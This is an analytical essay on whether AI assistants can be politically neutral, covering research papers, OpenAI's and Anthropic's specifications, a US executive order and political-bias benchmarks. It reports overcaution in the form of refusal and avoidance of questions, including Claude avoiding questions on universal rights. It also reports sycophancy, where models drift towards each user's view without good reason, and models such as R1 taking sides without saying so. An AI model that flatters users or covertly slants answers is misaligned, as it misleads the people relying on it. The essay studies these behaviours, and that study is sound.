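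An AI assistant could use a procedure to answer a disputed question, such as tossing a coin between yes and no or following the latest poll. But somebody would still have to choose the procedure and list the possible answers, just as somebody has to list the permitted actions in a game form. This shows that somebody chose the assistant's default, but not that the default takes a side. For example, an assistant that sets out both cases on rent control treats landlords and tenants alike. The same default would mislead people who ask whether vaccines cause autism, so the company has to decide which questions are open. People who disagree about vaccines will also disagree about whether the vaccine question is open.

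### How close an assistant can come to neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Anyone who values neutrality already values tolerance and civility. A moderate answer is not neutral, because moderates hold a political position too. Silence favours whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully check whether a system is neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. The texts and human ratings used in training also reflect people's biases. And because a model's wording is partly random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

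These reasons do not all count against the same kind of neutrality. The point about moderates shows that an assistant that takes the middle position on every question isn't neutral, but it doesn't show this of one that writes speeches for both the landlord and the tenant. The point about silence uses neutrality of effect as its standard, which few defenders of state neutrality demanded. Fisher and colleagues themselves mention that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. Their title therefore claims more than their argument establishes. Their practical advice, which describes eight ways to approximate neutrality, relies on Raz's milder idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

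| Level | Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| One answer | Avoidance | It says something related instead | The reply may frustrate users or hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to define "reasonable", and weak views may look strong |
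| One answer | Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels it | The answer may still persuade people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats users and political topics consistently | It ignores differences between users |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's leanings | It may reinforce what users already think |
| One system | System transparency | Its developer publishes its leanings | Users who know about a bias can still absorb it |
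| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Users may be confused, and unsafe systems may spread |

An assistant that tries to avoid taking a position can still seem to take one. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, the assistant might state only that the current share is 30 per cent, but the user may take this as an endorsement of that figure.

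Uniform neutrality comes closest to the substitution test. Fisher and colleagues write its main condition as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), meaning that system M answers question x in about the same way whether its information about the user is K or L. Someone who asks where to register to vote should get an equally useful reply in a conservative state and a liberal one. But a system can meet this condition by giving everyone the same slanted answer. Fisher and colleagues also want a system to express similar feelings about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which is not obviously neutral if one of them has a worse record.

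To find out which techniques existing models used for single answers, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 on several kinds of question. They decided beforehand that questions about voting and universal rights needed a plain answer, harmful requests a refusal, and most political questions a range of views. GPT-4o matched these choices best. It refused all 30 harmful requests and gave a range of views on 99.3 per cent of political opinion questions. R1 took a side without saying so on about 21 per cent of those questions, and Llama on 8 per cent. Claude was the most cautious. On universal rights, it gave a range of views 69 per cent of the time and avoided the question 17 per cent of the time.

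GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and when two people checked a small sample, the agreement rate was only 75 per cent. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores now matter less than the design. The researchers based the rights questions on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and treated Claude's balanced answers as a departure from what they wanted. Yet the declaration includes a right to seek asylum, which some voters would like to restrict or abolish, and those voters would consider the plain answer biased. The researchers rightly call their choices subjective, but this means they decided which questions were settled and which were open before they measured anything.

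### What companies and the American government require

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI wants its models to follow a "chain of command" that puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the models, then those of users. It says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one its models should pursue by themselves. It favors this arrangement because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. A substantive value therefore supports a largely content-free rule, as in Patten's account of the state.

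OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, said that users and developers could override most of its guidelines within boundaries set by the company. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, an objective point of view was a user-level default, so a user could ask for a one-sided essay instead. The rules against hateful content directed at protected groups, and against helping extremist agendas that promote violence, were at a higher level, so users could not override them. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that developers could override the default neutrality but could not use the model to deceive people. Free speech law in most democracies similarly allows wide freedom within limits that exclude hate speech. But here a company sets the limits, and it can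 change them without asking a legislature or a court.

Even when a request is well within the limit, the assistant has to decide what to mention. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticised OpenAI for implying that "important context" can be separated from controversy. In OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT helps a user start a tobacco company without raising ethical questions, but does not help one forge a doctor's signature, because forgery is illegal. The law is a convenient limit because the company does not have to defend it. But many people would expect an honest adviser to mention what tobacco does to customers, while others would resent an unrequested lecture. The user can settle this with an instruction, but only if he thinks to give one.

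In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic puts more weight than OpenAI does on giving a model good values and judgement of its own. On politics, however, the constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people of every party and keeps personal opinions private. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer a view. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people dislike the answer. When Claude should be reticent therefore depends largely on who counts as reasonable and informed, a problem that also arose in Quong's theory of the state.

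In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and "ideologically neutral". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into these models unless the user asks for the judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

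The order's general rule favours no party, and its exceptions resemble two of the techniques above: following the user's instructions and labelling a bias. But the dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the president's opponents. An official could enforce the rule equally against a model that had absorbed the president's slogans, though the order's wording encourages this less. The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment also protects companies, so a law telling them how to moderate speech might violate it.

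A dispute in July 2025, the month of Trump's order, showed how officials can use a demand for neutrality against AI companies. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a user asked chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism and some put Trump last. Bailey treated this as possible consumer deception and demanded information about how the companies trained their systems. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

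Content-free values could not have produced the ranking the user wanted, because ranking presidents requires a standard for comparing things such as a president's remarks and his policy towards Israel. A chatbot could have described each president's record and left the ranking to the user, but it would still have had to choose which facts to include. Bailey had legal power over companies whose answers displeased him, which is a good reason for someone other than a politician to judge whether an answer is neutral.

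### Measuring even-handedness

Both companies have tried to measure political bias themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. It worded each topic's questions in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative, and had a model grade the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That estimate is weak evidence of neutrality, because most people ask ChatGPT about recipes, code and homework, and an assistant could be badly biased about politics and still have a tiny overall rate.

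Anthropic's test, published a month later, is close to the substitution test in practice. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair made the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, compared with 97 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Gaps of a point or two between the leaders mean little because Anthropic wrote the prompts and used its own model to grade the answers. Whoever writes the pairs also decides which questions have two sides. If a pair asked for essays for and against vaccination, a model would score well by making them equally good.

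These tests mostly look at single answers, so they can miss what happens later in a conversation. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that an assistant can be balanced across all its users while agreeing with each of them. If a landlord calls rent control theft and a tenant calls it justice, an agreeable assistant may tell both that they have a point. Its answers will average out as neutral, but neither user hears an objection. Companies unintentionally encourage this when they train models on people's ratings, because raters sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them to a correct one that does not.

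Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore ask *why* a model changes its position. The model should reconsider if the landlord produces a study, but not if he only repeats himself more angrily. In a small trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 test items) and GPT-4o (100 items), both models tended to move towards the user on contested questions and seldom gave good reasons for doing so. The trial is too small to rank the models, and the researchers admit that people may dispute which reasons count as principled.

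Their objection applies to reflective neutrality, which Fisher and colleagues list as a way to be neutral. The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider what the user requested. A landlord who asks for a speech against rent control has chosen its content, but one who mentions his opinion while asking a question has not asked for agreement, so an assistant that simply agrees is not respecting his choice.

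### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Developers usually train an assistant's manner through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This tends to average out people's disagreements. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed three alternatives that have shaped later research.

Suppose someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and 60 per cent of residents would say yes, 30 per cent no, and 10 per cent only at weekends. An *Overton pluralistic* model, named after the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable, would explain all three answers in one reply. A *steerable* model would answer from whatever perspective the user specified, such as that of a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries. A *distributional* model would give one answer per conversation, and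 over a hundred conversations its answers would be about 60 yes, 30 no and 10 only at weekends.

| Kind | What the model gives | Where its limit lies |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Every reasonable answer | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | The answer that fits a chosen perspective | Which perspectives users may choose |
| Distributional | Each answer as often as a population gives it | Which population to copy |

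In the Overton case, the paper calls an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Developers may add restrictions, for instance for safety. They could use a poll to settle the second condition, but they would have to choose a threshold. The model would mention weekend bans if the threshold were 5 per cent but not if it were 15 per cent. Popularity is also an odd sign of reasonableness. In 1858, such a model would have presented the case for slavery as one reasonable view among others, which is close to what Senator Douglas wanted from the federal government.

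Steering avoids the poll but raises the question of whether a user may ask for the perspective of a neo-Nazi. Sorensen and colleagues say that developers may want to disallow some attributes, and admit that the selection could be subjective or arbitrary. They also worry that a model asked to speak for a whole group will produce a stereotype. Distributional pluralism makes a common opinion appear often even when it is harmful. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting it to reasonable answers, but this again requires a threshold for what counts as reasonable. The approach suits a researcher simulating a survey better than a resident seeking advice, who gets whichever opinion the model happens to produce.

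### A fixed floor

*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that pluralism needs a limit that does not depend on people's preferences. It cites a UNICEF estimate that about 80 per cent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. Roughly 30 per cent of adults believe parents need physical punishment to raise a child properly. In the Arab countries the paper discusses, many people regard finding a job through personal connections as normal, and in some of these countries, fewer than half say taking a bribe is never justifiable. A model that copied local opinion would help keep such practices going.

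One proposal is a minimum set of four values: competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The last three are constraints. A system first discards any response that is false, dishonest or unlawful, then gives the most competent of those that remain. If none remain, it refuses. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not tell a patient a comforting lie, even if the lie would make him more likely to take his medicine.

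Above the floor, a system can adapt its manner to local custom and its advice to real differences in values, such as how much weight a family gives to caring for elderly parents. Kazeev and Phan let custom decide dates, diet and formality. They make an exception for units of measurement, because they consider Imperial units an offence against science and common sense. The exception reads like a joke, but it also shows how easily someone who sets a floor can add a personal preference to it.

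These are substantive values, and Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition. They reply that each value can be checked against something other than public opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against the system's own estimates, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. This is convincing for accuracy, since the earth's shape does not depend on a poll. It is less convincing for lawfulness, because a king could apply a law against mocking him with perfect predictability. Kazeev and Phan say that by lawfulness they do not mean obeying every statute. When a law only requires silence, as European law sometimes does about a person's past, a system should comply narrowly and disclose that it has left something out. When a law requires a false statement, no response satisfies the floor.

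The floor also excludes less than Kazeev and Phan want. More than 130 jurisdictions allow parents to hit their children at home. A system could help a parent in one of them plan a spanking without saying anything false, dishonest or unlawful. To be accurate, it might have to mention evidence that spanking harms children, but a parent could accept that harm for the sake of obedience. The competence requirement does not exclude the request either, since Kazeev and Phan leave disputed goals to the user. To refuse, the system would need a further value, such as protecting children from violence. The same problem arises with hate speech, because the floor can exclude false claims about refugees but not a sincere wish that they would all leave.

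They want developers to publish successive versions of the floor and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge them. But they do not want those communities to negotiate the floor from scratch, because people who accept bribery or caste segregation might agree on a floor that allows these practices. They say the organisations that run benchmarks and audits already govern the floor in practice.

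### A say over the categories

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that the people an AI system affects should have a say in its categories, evidence and revision. He calls this pluralism of *procedure* and distinguishes it from pluralism of *outcomes*, where a system gives varied answers. A system can give varied answers without giving people that say. For example, it might describe a street from five perspectives that all assume a camera can show whether the street is inclusive.

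His evidence comes from three related projects on urban AI. In one, which involved 30 community organisations over two years, participants proposed 634 concepts, consolidated them into six criteria, such as safety and comfort, and made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Training then turned these judgements into simple preferences by majority vote. Participants had often chosen neither image, perhaps because they saw a trade-off or because a picture could not answer the question, but a preference for one image over the other cannot record this.

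In another project, the model could associate inclusive streets with attractive ones, but the participants had also talked about acceptance and belonging. In a third project, 12 people labelled 100 urban scenes. On some questions they disagreed more than chance would predict, so there was no stable right answer to score a model against.

Mushkani would publish such disagreements instead of averaging them away. He would also give participants defined powers, such as a right to pause a release or to receive an answer from a named official, because a workshop that cannot change anything lets people speak without giving them authority. He acknowledges that his cases are concentrated in one field and that nobody has yet shown that his framework improves decisions.

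Mushkani also sets a substantive limit on his procedure by excluding claims that deny other people equal standing or make targeted harm possible. If residents decided that a street is safe only when no homeless people are on it, he would not let a model learn that definition. Kazeev and Phan's floor would not clearly forbid it, because the residents are stating a value rather than making a false claim. Mushkani's proposal therefore has the more explicit moral limit, even though it relies on procedure. He wants public procedures to set such limits, with reasons and a right of appeal, but he requires those procedures to respect rights, so somebody must decide some of the rights beforehand. Benhabib reached a similar position about the rules of discussion. Mushkani also has to say who counts as affected. The homeless people on the street are affected, but they may be the least likely to attend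 a workshop.

A third proposal would let each user choose a substantive goal. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They recognise that this could become paternalistic, so they want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them, with many centres of oversight instead of one. A man who asks an assistant to help him stop gambling has authorised it to discourage him when he later asks for betting tips, whereas a company that discouraged every gambler would be imposing its own view. The distinction is sound, but if the man later withdraws his permission, the assistant must still decide which of his two requests to follow.

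### Values with no common scale

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of values will fail as AI systems become more capable and independent. One of his three reasons comes from Isaiah Berlin, who thought that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one scores higher or they tie. If Berlin is right, some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others, so no utility function can represent human values completely.

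Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Its designers could avoid weighing these values by keeping a list of every option that no other option beats on all four. But a disputed post must either stay up or come down, so the system has to apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or refer the decision to a person. Written principles do not help, because an instruction to be helpful and harmless does not settle what to do when the two conflict.

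Many proposals for AI systems governed by neutral values run into trouble at their limits because a system can represent every view about a post but can carry out only one decision. This does not show that the decision must be arbitrary. Judges have no common scale for comparing free speech with a victim's safety, but they can still give reasons, follow earlier cases and treat similar speakers alike. Strict constraints also avoid some weighing. If honesty is a strict constraint, nobody has to work out how much kindness would justify a lie, although whoever set the constraint has already decided that no amount would.

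Spizzirri objects only to statements of values that have stopped changing in response to the system they govern. He would keep revising them, but he leaves open whether anyone can build a system that develops its values this way. Revision would also help with his worry that words such as "consent" change their meaning once people become attached to AI companions. It would help less with Berlin's problem, because a moderator deciding what to do with a post today can't use next year's revision.

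### Liberal norms between humans and AI systems

The AI systems discussed so far are instruments that people share, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how humans should treat AI systems that have values of their own. Writers on AI risk often imagine a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith separates the worry that such a machine would kill and steal from the worry that its values would shape the future instead of ours.

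To isolate the second worry, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, hard-working and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference", much like the prude's in Sen's example. On this view, people who live together have to respect certain boundaries, such as those around bodies, homes and property, but they do not have to share goals.

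Carlsmith then supposes that the sect grows, entirely by fair means, until it controls most of the future's resources. Other people remain safe and are richer than they are today, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from an invasion, and he would not justify violence against the sect as he would against invaders. Like Nozick, he respects a boundary even when the result is bad. But he still calls the result bad, which he can do only because he also has substantive values.

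Some acts are forbidden even within these boundaries. Nobody may torture a child at home, and Carlsmith thinks the same would apply to torturing a digital mind on a private computer. He leaves open how to define property, and whether a state may tax rich agents who value paperclips to help poor ones who value staples. He admits that drawing these lines probably requires specifically human values and that liberalism is not a fully "neutral arbiter". He still argues that different values alone don't justify excluding an AI system from influence over a society it shares with us, at least if its interests matter morally. Excluding it because it isn't human would be prejudice based on species, and objections to what it wants could also justify excluding many humans.

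Unlike the paperclip-loving sect, which arrived with its values, an AI system gets its values largely from the company that trains it. In another essay, Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which imagines a generation able to fix the values of everyone who comes after it. Lewis thought these "conditioners" would be tyrants unless they answered to a moral law that bound them as well as their descendants. He contrasted a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about, with old birds that teach young ones to fly, which is something they do themselves.

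Carlsmith thinks Lewis was wrong about a good deal, but he takes the comparison seriously because developers cannot simply decline to shape an AI system's values. Leaving those values to chance or to the pursuit of profit may be dangerous. A worldwide vote would not solve the problem either, because the voters would be few compared with all the people and AI systems who would later live with the choice but could not take part in it.
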